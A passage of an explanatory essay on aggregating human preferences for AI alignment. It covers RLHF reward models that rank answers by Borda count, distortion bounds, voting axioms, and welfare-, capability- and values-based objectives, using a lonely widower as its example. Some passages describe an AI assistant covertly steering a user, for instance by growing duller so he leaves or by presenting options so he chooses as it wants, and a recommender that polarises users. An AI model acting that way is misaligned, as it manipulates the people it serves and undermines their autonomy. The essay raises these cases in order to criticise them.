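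A similar question is *whose* preferences to include. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) models an economy in which advanced AI systems trade alongside people. An institution gives each person or system a weight between 0 and 1 for its moral status, and those with a weight of 0 are left out of the comparison. The model takes these weights as given. Who set them would matter a great deal, because AI systems may be able to copy themselves, and each copy that counted would add to the total in a plain sum.

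### Social welfare functions for AI

In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply welfare economics to AI systems that affect many people. They distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. A recommender that keeps people on a site, as its operator intends, but makes their politics more polarised may be directly aligned and socially misaligned, because it harms people without their agreement.

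Korinek and Balwit suggest that, ideally, a socially aligned system would maximise a social welfare function. This suits AI developers, who already train systems to maximise a number. But they warn that a badly chosen function will do harm even if the people who chose it meant well. For example, if the function treats each person's utility as proportional to what they consume, maximising it means maximising total consumption, regardless of who gets it. Social welfare functions also tend to leave out rights and duties.

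Korinek and Balwit think the ideal is unattainable because people disagree too much for society to have a complete ranking. They instead propose a partial ranking of only the comparisons people generally agree on, such as that saving lives is better than not saving them. A system is socially aligned if it never acts against this ranking. Where people disagree, society may leave operators free to choose, as it does when companies compete, or settle the matter through politics. They expect larger groups to agree on less, so a system that serves the whole world would get less guidance than one that serves a club.

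The partial ranking requires much less information than a sum because it needs no common scale or weights, but it still depends on how much agreement is enough. Korinek and Balwit would accept near-universal agreement so that the ranking covers more choices, but this can allow Condorcet's loop again. Suppose twenty options are arranged in a circle, and twenty equal-sized groups each rank them in clockwise order, starting from a different option. Then 95% of people prefer each option to the next one around the circle. A machine that compares thousands of options is more likely to encounter such a loop than a committee that compares three. Complete unanimity can't produce a loop, but people can unanimously prefer something that is bad for all of them, as Alice and Bob did with their bet.

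### One system for everyone

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that, even if someone solved all these problems, using a single AI system to infer, combine and act on everyone's preferences would be central planning on a vast scale. The system would have to learn what billions of people want and coordinate production to match, whereas markets divide that work among many people who each know their own circumstances. The researchers also doubt that any developer would build such a system, since companies answer to investors and governments. A developer that did would hold enormous power, and they expect the system would end up serving its creators' values.

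More capable machines could weaken the objection about computation, but they would strengthen the one about power, because a system that could plan for everyone would be worth more to anyone who wanted to control it. Korinek and Balwit raise a similar concern about a perfect altruist who runs an AI system on society's behalf. If the altruist misjudges what people want, or people change their minds, the altruist becomes a dictator unless a democratic process can correct the mistake.

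Neither concern rules out combining preferences on a smaller scale. A hospital needs some rule for allocating kidneys, and patients can challenge a published formula more easily than a doctor's private judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such rules can be useful as procedures, though they would rather have many AI systems that follow negotiated norms than one that maximises total preference satisfaction. Developers also combine people's judgements whenever they train a model on ratings from more than one person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this training as a chain from people's judgements to a learned objective to the system's behaviour. The way developers fit that objective works as a voting rule, whether or not they intended it to.

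## How preference training combines people who disagree

Developers who use RLHF usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit one reward model to all of them. The model has no record of who made each choice. If one annotator prefers a short answer and another prefers a long one, the fitting process treats the difference as random error, as if one person had chosen inconsistently. The model still scores one answer higher, so its ranking matches one annotator's preference and not the other's.

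Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under certain conditions, a reward model trained on the preferences of people who disagree ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from eighteenth-century France. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last, and the option with the most points wins. Counting how often each option wins in pairwise comparisons gives the same ranking.

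### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose a user asks how to fill in a tax form. Answer A is short and assumes the reader knows the technical terms, B explains the terms, and C explains everything at great length. Sixty per cent of the annotators know the terms and rank the answers A, B, C, from best to worst. The other forty per cent are beginners and rank them B, C, A. Annotators always choose the answer they rank higher. The table shows how often each answer wins.

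| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B gets the most votes across the three pairs because everyone prefers it to C. If annotators see each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, when only 40% do.

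This happens because no three scores can reproduce all three percentages. Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. For B, the model predicts 0.58 wins against A and 0.82 against C, which add up to its actual total of 1.4. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores end up in the same order as the actual totals.

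If the developer removes C, only the comparison between A and B is left, and A wins by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The method therefore violates the condition in Arrow's theorem that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. In practice, the winner depends on which answers the developer sampled and how often annotators see each pair. With all three answers included, A wins if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

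Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues produced this reversal in a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). They generated 2,048 artificial choices between colours from a population with the same pattern of preferences. The model trained with RLHF almost always named the colour corresponding to B. When the researchers dropped the third colour, the model switched to the majority's favourite.

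Pooling also gives annotators a reason to lie. If just over a third of the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win.

The Borda result assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited comparisons, and an equal chance of drawing each pair. It also assumes that the reward model can give any answer any score, subject to a small penalty on large scores. Real reward models have to generalise from relatively few comparisons to answers nobody has rated, so they won't follow the Borda count exactly.

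### How much people care

B may be the better winner here. It is nobody's last choice, and the beginners can't use A. The Borda count gives some weight to this, because the beginners rank C between B and A, which suggests that they strongly prefer B to A. If C is removed, the rankings no longer provide that evidence.

Suppose we compare only A and B, and can measure everyone's utility on a common scale. The majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, since the explanations slow them down only a little. The beginners value A at 0 and B at 1. Average utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 for A and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 for B, but the pooled choices still favour A by 60 to 40.

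Collecting more choices of this kind wouldn't help. If the majority valued B at 0 and the beginners valued A at 0.9, everyone would choose as before, but A would average 0.96 and B 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited error-free comparisons. In their example, a college admissions chatbot mostly serves users from richer families. Most of these users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs.

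Pooling does rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The tax example doesn't meet this condition, because people disagree far more about A than about B.

Noisy choices carry some information about how strongly people prefer an option. Under the choice formula with β at 1, the majority picks A only 52% of the time because they hardly care, while the beginners pick B 73% of the time, so B wins 58% of the pooled choices. A overtakes B only when β exceeds about 16, at which point the majority picks A more than 83% of the time. Choices carry this information only if people choose more consistently when more is at stake.

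Developers could ask for ratings instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a standard fit to numerical ratings recovers the average rating. But that average is meaningful only if people use the rating scale in the same way.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method does achieve, in the worst case. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses according to the choice formula. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

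(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

If people pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. The best possible method then guarantees only 43% of the highest achievable average.

To see why no method can do better, suppose about 19% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The many people who weakly prefer other answers balance the few who strongly prefer A, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the other answers, although its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08.

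RLHF has a weaker guarantee than the best method. If training can move the language model any distance from its starting point, RLHF's distortion in this example can exceed 2.34 but can't exceed the square of that figure, about 5.5. But developers normally keep the model close to its starting point, which can make the distortion much larger. The reward model fits common comparisons best. If the restriction leaves the language model choosing mainly between two answers that annotators rarely compared, the reward model may score the worse one higher. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of sampling the pairs it has no upper limit.

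These are worst cases the researchers constructed, and the losses for real users may be much smaller. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, fits the same kind of scores to users' votes. The top-ranked model may therefore be less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

### When the fit overrides unanimous agreement

Social choice theorists often judge voting rules by axioms, meaning conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward fitting against two of them:

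- **Pareto optimality:** the reward model respects every unanimous preference, as Arrow also required.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's preferences on every pair fit together into a ranking, and the reward model can represent that ranking, it adopts it.

When the reward is linear, meaning that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, standard fitting fails both tests. The proof uses three answers and a near-copy of each. People disagree about how to rank the three answers, and the large differences between them determine which weights fit best. The same weights also rank each answer against its near-copy. In one of these pairs everyone prefers the copy, but the best-fitting weights give the original a higher score.

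The violation of Pareto optimality depends on the linear restriction, because the Borda count alone never overrides a unanimous preference. The proof doesn't directly apply to the large neural networks that developers train, because the networks' features also change during training. It does apply if developers fix the features and train only the final layer's weights.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both axioms. It ranks answers by how many others each one beats by majority, and follows that ranking as closely as a linear reward allows without overriding any unanimous preference. The rule makes little use of the size of majorities, so it loses the information about intensity that noisy choices contain. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a less strict method that violates the two axioms less often than standard fitting does.

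### Alternatives to a single pooled score

A developer can start by finding out where annotators disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But the method penalises any answer that divides people, including one that a minority needs.

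Maura-Rivero and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose a rule called *maximal lotteries*. It gives each answer a probability, chosen so that answers drawn using any other set of probabilities would win at most half of their comparisons against answers drawn using this one. If one answer beats every other by majority, it gets a probability of 1. In their experiment, the majority's favourite colour won whether or not a third colour was included. When three equal groups' preferences formed a loop, so that each colour lost to another by majority, their model named each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrarily. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback approximates this rule, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the method achieves the best possible distortion.

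That guarantee depends on annotators' choices being noisy. As the choices become more consistent, the bound grows without limit. If annotators make no errors, maximal lotteries always select A in the tax example, so the beginners never get an answer they can use.

Other researchers sort annotators into groups, fit a reward model to each, and maximise the score of the worst-off group. This rule would choose B for the tax question, because the worst-off group gets 0.9 under B instead of 0. But it would also impose a large loss on most people if that gave the worst-off group a tiny gain. And it requires the groups' scores to be on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide.

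If people don't need to share an answer, a system can give them different ones. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for users who belong to several overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, giving each training method only one simulated comparison per person. For each group, they divided the welfare from the best single policy for that group by the welfare the group actually received. The ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Nash learning did worse on this measure than serving coffee at random, which scored 1.12, because it raised average welfare partly by making several groups worse off.

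This method requires information about which groups users belong to, both in training and in use, so users give up some privacy. Full personalisation requires even more about each person. Neither approach can resolve a disagreement about a shared outcome, such as who gets a kidney, or protect other people from what a user wants.

### Choosing among welfare consequences

For shared decisions, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest choosing directly among the effects a system could have on people's welfare (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, August 2026). They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. They define a system's *impact* as how much more of each feature its choices produce, on average, than tossing a coin between the options would.

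Suppose a program gives kidneys to patients who gain two more years of life but have waited one year less than patients chosen by a coin toss. Someone who values each year of life gained at 3 and each year of waiting at 1 would score the program at 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 relative to the coin toss, and would prefer the program. Someone who values them at 1 and 4 would score it at 2 − 4 = −2, and would prefer the coin toss.

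Because welfare is linear in the impact, a designer can use standard optimisation methods to find the system with the highest weighted sum of welfare, which is the form that Harsanyi's theorem supports. The designer can also add conditions, such as a minimum level of welfare for everyone. Adding this minimum is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

The paper also compares RLHF to copying a random annotator on each question. The two have the same average impact if the RLHF system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training and chooses with the probabilities that the fitted model predicts. This is compatible with the Borda result, which concerns a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer. In the tax example, choosing with the fitted probabilities and copying a random annotator would both select A in 40% of comparisons, B in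 47% and C in 13%. When choices are error-free, copying random annotators also removes the annotators' incentive to lie.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these ideas to four sets of human choices. The last column of the table shows how much total welfare is lost by copying a random person instead of maximising the sum.

| Choices about | Features | Individual choices predicted correctly | Welfare lost |
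|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a kidney | 5 | 88% | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 15 | 75% | 26.0% |
| Who gets donated food | 7 | 80% | 31.0% |
| Whom a runaway vehicle should spare | 20 | 60% | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 annotators, RLHF, random copying and the rule that maximised total welfare each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. A floor on each person's welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences made everyone else worse off.

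The researchers tested the linearity assumption by adding the square of each feature. This clearly improved predictions only for kidneys, and leaving out the squares lowered welfare by at most 4% in any of the four sets. However, the test can't detect a consideration that is missing from the features. The runaway-vehicle figures are particularly uncertain, since a model that predicts 60% of someone's choices between two options is only slightly better than guessing. The total also depends on comparing how strongly different people care, which the researchers infer from how consistently each person chooses. Someone who answers carefully can therefore count for more than someone who cares just as much but answers in a hurry.

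None of this work shows a developer using such a rule in a released product. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used artificial data and a small model, and the other tests used people's existing ratings and choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights and the floors. Developers who use ordinary RLHF already set weights when they decide whom to hire as annotators and how many comparisons each one makes.

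## Objectives proposed in place of preference satisfaction

Walter is retired, his wife died last year, and on most days he speaks to nobody. He asks an AI assistant to keep him company from breakfast until bedtime and to stop suggesting that he join a club. A neighbour has invited him to play cards on Thursdays, but he keeps putting it off.

An assistant that maximises the satisfaction of Walter's current preferences will agree, and he will probably rate it highly. It is less clear whether this is good for him, since he may need a few months of easy company while he grieves, or he may be settling into a life without other people. Critics of preference satisfaction have suggested five other objectives for an AI system, each with different implications for Walter.

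### Welfare itself

The most direct alternative is to aim at Walter's welfare, measured without relying on his preferences. A developer could ask him from time to time how satisfied he is with his life, from 0 to 10. Or they could draw up an objective list of goods and estimate how much of each he has.

Laukkonen and colleagues propose "positive alignment", which aims at welfare, or "flourishing" in their terms. They argue that developers can learn from most alignment research what a system must not do, but little about what a good one would do. A chatbot could pass every safety test and still take up years of Walter's evenings without doing him any good. As a measure of flourishing, they point to research that covers health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and close relationships. Developers would write tests for these outcomes, add examples of wise and considerate conversation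 to the training data, and keep revising both as they learn how users fare over time. Few such tests exist so far.

A machine that aimed at welfare would have no reason to flatter people or make them dependent on it, unless doing so improved their lives. People who have adapted to hardship may say they are content, so a machine that relied on reported satisfaction could mistake low expectations for a good life. An objective list avoids this mistake. Reports are also easy to influence. If finding a dime can make people say they are happier with their lives, a machine that talks to Walter all day could surely raise his reported satisfaction too, for instance by asking him just after it has made him laugh.

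An objective list needs weights. Suppose the constant company Walter asks for would raise his mood from 3 to 6 out of 10 but lower his score for close relationships from 4 to 2, because he would stop answering his sister's calls. With equal weights, he gains 1 point (3 − 2). If relationships count double, he loses 1 point (3 − 4). The assistant should agree to his request in the first case but not in the second.

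Laukkonen and colleagues combine hedonist, desire-based and objective list theories with perfectionism, on which people live well by exercising human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom. They don't propose weights for these elements, but expect them to support one another, as when a virtue helps someone reach a goal and reaching it makes them happy. This often happens, but when it does, nearly any theory of welfare would lead to the same advice. When the elements conflict, as they do for Walter, there is no agreed way to weigh them, and this is the most serious problem with welfare as an objective.

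They answer that people and communities should decide for themselves what kind of flourishing a system promotes. This prevents a developer from imposing its own weights. But if Walter chooses the weights, the assistant is again acting on his preferences, this time about what sort of life to lead.

### Capabilities

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum proposed judging how people are doing by their *capabilities*, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. In Sen's standard example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. Capabilities also depend on more than what people own, since a bicycle is no use to a person who can't ride it. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes bodily health, play and affiliation with others, and she wants governments to bring everyone up to a minimum level of each. Sen declined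 to fix a single list and left the choice to public discussion.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies the idea to an economy in which AI systems do much of the valuable intellectual work. Prices could then be a poor guide to benefit, because an excellent AI tutor might cost almost nothing to run. People's choices could be a poor guide too, because an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow".

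Ruan would instead value a system by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it. The distribution of the gains matters, and below certain thresholds a gain of one kind can't make up for a loss of another. Suppose AI systems start running a town's economy. On scales from 0 to 10, residents' material security rises from 5 to 9, while their control over their own lives falls from 5 to 3. The total rises from 10 to 12, but the change fails if the threshold for control is 4. Ruan still counts prices, profits and output as partial evidence of value. The theory has no formula yet, because Ruan thinks people should openly settle the thresholds and the distribution rule before anyone writes one.

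An assistant that aimed at Walter's capabilities would ask whether he is *able* to have human company. If he avoids the card game because he can't follow a conversation in a noisy room, it could help him get a hearing aid. If he can go and would still rather talk to the assistant, it has no further reason to press him. But it would have to consider how its own constant company affects him. After a year of it, he might no longer have the nerve to talk to strangers, which would make him less able to make friends even though nobody had stopped him.

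A measure of capabilities doesn't depend on what people want, so it isn't distorted when they adapt to hardship or when a machine creates new wants. However, a person's capabilities include things they could do but don't, and these leave no record. If Walter never plays cards, his behaviour doesn't show whether he can't face it or doesn't care for cards. A developer could ask him, but people are often wrong about what they could manage. For a machine that has to learn its objective from data, this is probably a bigger obstacle than disagreement about which capabilities belong on the list.

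### Opportunity

The economist Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the "inner rational agent", would leave even the list to the people concerned. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that economists should stop trying to work out what is good for people and ask what opportunities they have. People whose preferences are unstable can still have more or fewer options. If every option in menu A is also in menu B, then B gives a person at least as much opportunity as A:

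A ⊆ B implies that B is at least as good as A

Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria, but he has the same two options however the staff arrange them. Banning cake would leave him with less opportunity, and we can say this without deciding whether cake or fruit is better for him. Economists have long known that competitive markets are Pareto efficient if people have consistent preferences. Sugden shows that, under similar assumptions about the market, a comparable result about opportunity holds even when people's preferences are inconsistent.

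To apply this to an AI system, a developer would compare the options people have with and without the system. They would not need to find out what anyone really prefers or correct anyone's mistakes. A person with few options has little opportunity, however content they are, so adaptation doesn't distort the measure. But Sugden's criterion treats all added options alike, whether a new school or a new brand of cigarettes, whereas Nussbaum cares which options people have.

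The criterion also leaves most pairs of menus unranked. If one town has a library and a pool and another has a library and a theatre, neither menu contains the other. Ranking menus by their number of options would avoid this, but it would rank ten brands of cigarettes above one school.

More options can also make people worse off. The average student in the study of TikTok and Instagram would have paid for everyone on campus to lose access to TikTok. A defender of opportunity can reply that TikTok also removed the option of living among people who don't use it. That seems right, but then we can't tell whether a new product expands people's opportunities without knowing how it affects everyone else.

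For Walter, the criterion favours agreeing to keep him company, since refusing would remove an option. The assistant should also tell him about the card game if he doesn't know about it. But it could mention the game only once, in a flat voice, and begin a new story every time he looked at the clock. He would have the same options but be much less likely to go. The way a cafeteria presents its food might decide what Joe has for lunch, but a machine that talks to someone all day can influence nearly everything they choose. An objective based only on which options people have gives the machine no reason to avoid influencing them this way.

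### Values as criteria of choice

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose that AI systems learn what people care about *when* they choose. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want one that is open and that is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something they care about for its own sake.

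Values in this sense are more specific than words like "freedom" or "tradition", and less partisan than slogans. In one test question, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. The interviews produced criteria for a good reply, such as whether it helps her make her own choice and whether it helps her find people with more life experience who can give her perspective. These took the place of answers a participant might once have given, such as "pro-choice" or "follow the religious leader". A person on either side of the abortion debate could see the point of both criteria.

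Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers pick a question that a user might ask a chatbot.
2. A language model interviews each participant about what matters in answering it, and summarises the result on a "values card".
3. Participants look at pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser for that situation.
4. The researchers combine these judgements into a *moral graph*, in which each link leads from one card to another that people consider wiser in that context.

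A chatbot could then answer using the values that people judged wisest for the kind of situation the user is in. Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. 89.1% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had judged a different value wiser than theirs. Values held by people with relevant experience often ranked highly. On the abortion question, for example, these included values from women who had sought advice about an abortion, although nobody had designated them as experts.

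This is an impressive level of agreement on divisive subjects. It shows that people accept the procedure, but not that the winning values are wise or that a chatbot would give better answers by following them. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph. Participants also said they finished with a clearer idea of what was important to them. They may have discovered what they already valued, or the chatbot that interviewed them may have helped shape their values.

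*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from chatbots to companies, markets and governments. Edelman and colleagues argue that information about what people value gets lost at each level. A user wants meaningful connection, which a platform records as daily active users and investors see as quarterly revenue. A preference ranking also loses information, because it leaves out people's reasons. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships has the same ranking whether they are ambitious or under pressure from others. The paper proposes "thick models of value" that represent why people value something, how it relates to their other values, and which norms they share with others. An assistant with such a model might infer that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues concede that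 these models are still mostly theoretical.

In Walter's case, one card might be about whether a reply makes him feel less alone tonight, and another about whether it brings him closer to people who could know him for years. Participants who have been widowed might judge the second wiser once the first few months have passed. An assistant guided by the second value would ask Walter what he misses. If he misses having someone to tell about his day, it might suggest that he ring his sister each evening, which he hadn't ruled out.

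But people's stated judgements that one value is wiser than another can also be wrong, and they can form a loop, as majority votes can. Walter may also disagree with other widowed people about what is wise, and an assistant that follows the graph anyway would overrule him with their opinions about how to grieve. An assistant that follows his own card depends on his judgement again, though the card contains more information about what he cares about than his request does.

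### Norms for the machine's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles, and that everyone a system affects should help negotiate those norms. People with very different aims can agree on such norms because they all gain from them. For example, accountants must not help clients hide income, even if a client wants them to. This norm protects people outside the conversation without anyone having to measure the client's gain and the public's loss on a common scale.

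Gabriel, whose preferred target was values, likewise looks for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements. He considers several ways to find them. One is to look for overlap between existing moral outlooks, perhaps in the idea of human rights. Another is to ask which principles people would choose for AI behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. A third is to combine people's actual views through voting and discussion.

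Developers can already train models on written norms. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and developers then train it on the results. In a collective version, members of the public propose principles and vote on them. Klingefjord and colleagues report that the statements that won broad support included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun".

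Anyone can agree that an AI system should do the right thing, because the principle doesn't specify what that is. More specific principles are more useful but attract more disagreement, so developers tend to appeal to what people *would* agree to if they were reasonable. The main weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide what reasonable people would accept, and their answer will probably resemble what they already believe.

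The answer for Walter depends on the assistant's role. If it is entertainment, like a radio, it can stay on. If it is a carer, it should notice that he has stopped going out and raise the subject. If it is a companion, we might expect it to listen, to be honest about being a machine, and never to discourage his other friendships. People or products already fill all of these roles, and Walter's request fits each one. A company that sells monthly subscriptions to a companion has a reason to choose the entertainment role. Under the approach of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Walter, his sister and others like them should have a say in that choice, but so far companies mostly make it themselves.

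### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave. Both documents are closest to the role-based approach, though the companies also use ideas from the other approaches.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic published in January 2026, asks Claude to consider what users immediately want, what they are ultimately trying to achieve, and the standards they take for granted. Claude should also respect their right to make decisions about their own lives and give weight to their "long-term flourishing". Safety and ethics should generally come first if they conflict with these considerations.

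The document says that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it unless they would endorse this on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for them. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people see because they get something of value from it, not because they feel compelled to.

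Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid imposing its own idea of what is good for people, and suggest that it draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being good for someone. On their account, most people see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of care.

According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the version of OpenAI's Model Spec published on 29 October 2026 is based on five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. OpenAI treats the first as the foundation and wants its models to understand what people want, not just follow instructions word for word. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes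 supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to the idea of capabilities.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance on how far a model should look beyond a user's request. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more carefully. For example, it can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency.

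A year earlier, OpenAI had also added a section called "Respect real-world ties". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and includes examples about loneliness. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority, so users and developers could not override it.

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably both want their models to talk to Walter, and neither would want them to encourage him to give up other people. Their reasons differ more. Askell and colleagues treat well-being as something Claude should weigh alongside what Walter wants, so it could in principle justify some pressure. OpenAI relies mainly on what he would conclude for himself if he thought about it, which is close to his informed preference. The reflection test for reliance on Claude works the same way, so Anthropic's approach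 combines the two.

Walter's case is difficult because he may still want constant company after thinking it over. Neither document settles how often a model should raise the subject after he has said no. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Even where the guidance is clear, models may not follow it. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of its constitution.

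### Paternalism

People who want to keep preferences as the objective usually object that the alternatives are paternalistic, meaning that they interfere with people's choices for their own good. Walter is an adult who has known himself for seventy years, while the assistant has known him for a few weeks. If he says he isn't ready to see people, he may well be right.

Laukkonen and colleagues accept that positive alignment could become paternalistic. They distinguish *consented guidance*, in which a user asks a system to help them live up to goals they have set themselves, from *technocratic imposition*, in which someone else sets the goals. They compare consented guidance to hiring a lawyer or seeing a doctor. We consult them because they know more than we do and may tell us things we don't want to hear, but we still make the final decision.

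Suppose Walter told the assistant in January, "If I'm still talking only to you by April, push me to go out." Pushing him in April then carries out his own instruction. But he may say in April that he has changed his mind, and the assistant has to decide whether what he said in January or what he says now has authority. Consent also can't justify guidance he never asked for, and most people have never told a chatbot what sort of person they hope to become.

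An assistant can inform someone without steering them. It can tell Walter once that the card game is still on and that it thinks he might enjoy it, then drop the subject if he says no. If he is right about himself, he loses a few seconds. If he has been putting it off out of nerves, the reminder may be all he needs. The assistant would be steering him if it became slightly duller every Thursday afternoon so that he would get bored and leave. That might work better, but he would have good reason to resent it if he found out. An assistant that only informs him can aim at his welfare without being paternalistic in the way most people object to. Like a good doctor, it will also fail to help some people who refuse good advice.

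Critics of preference satisfaction sometimes reply that it is paternalistic too. As Edelman and colleagues point out, anyone who corrects people's preferences also relies on outside judgements about human flourishing. This is a good reply to anyone who favours informed or ideal preferences, but not to someone who would simply do what Walter asks. That person, however, has to accept the results when Walter asks for something that harms him.

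### Who defines the good

A company that adopts a mistaken idea of the good life could apply it to hundreds of millions of people on the same day, whereas a doctor who gives bad advice affects a few thousand patients. This is a stronger objection than paternalism because it would hold even if every user had agreed to be guided.

OpenAI has made a similar argument about its own models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers a chain of command in which users and developers can change most of the defaults. This limits how far OpenAI decides what is good for people, but it still writes the rules that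 users and developers cannot change.

According to a commentary in Lawfare, the ethics expressed in Anthropic's constitution is Western and individualist, with privacy, autonomy and individual well-being among its core values. In many families, a widower like Walter would move in with his children, and they would have a say in how he spends his days. They might think that an assistant that considers only what *he* would endorse on reflection has misunderstood the situation.

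Laukkonen and colleagues reply that every way of training a model involves values, and that it is better to state them. For example, safety training may teach a model to refuse to help build a bomb but not to refuse to help run a factory farm more efficiently. This reflects a view about animals, even if no one has stated it. Preference training isn't neutral either, because the developer chooses whose comparisons to use and how to combine them. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that many institutions and communities should oversee AI systems and adapt them to their own values, to limit the power of any one company.

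That would spread the power more widely, but would not always give individuals more of it. A religious community that configures an assistant for its members may have a firmer idea of how they should live than Anthropic does. Preference satisfaction retains an advantage here, because Walter can contradict a machine's account of what he wants, and his word counts as evidence. If he disputes its account of what is good for him, his disagreement may only look like another symptom of his loneliness. A developer who chooses a different objective could preserve some of this protection by letting users see what the system is aiming at, object to it and turn the system off.

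### The need for evidence of what people want

All of these objectives are hard to pursue without learning a good deal about people's preferences. Friendship may be on every objective list, but the list doesn't show whether Walter would get on better with the card players or with a choir. To find out what he can do, someone has to ask him what he has tried and what puts him off. Klingefjord and colleagues learned about values by interviewing people about their choices and asking them to compare the results. Norms for companions would be worse if nobody asked lonely people what they wanted from a companion.

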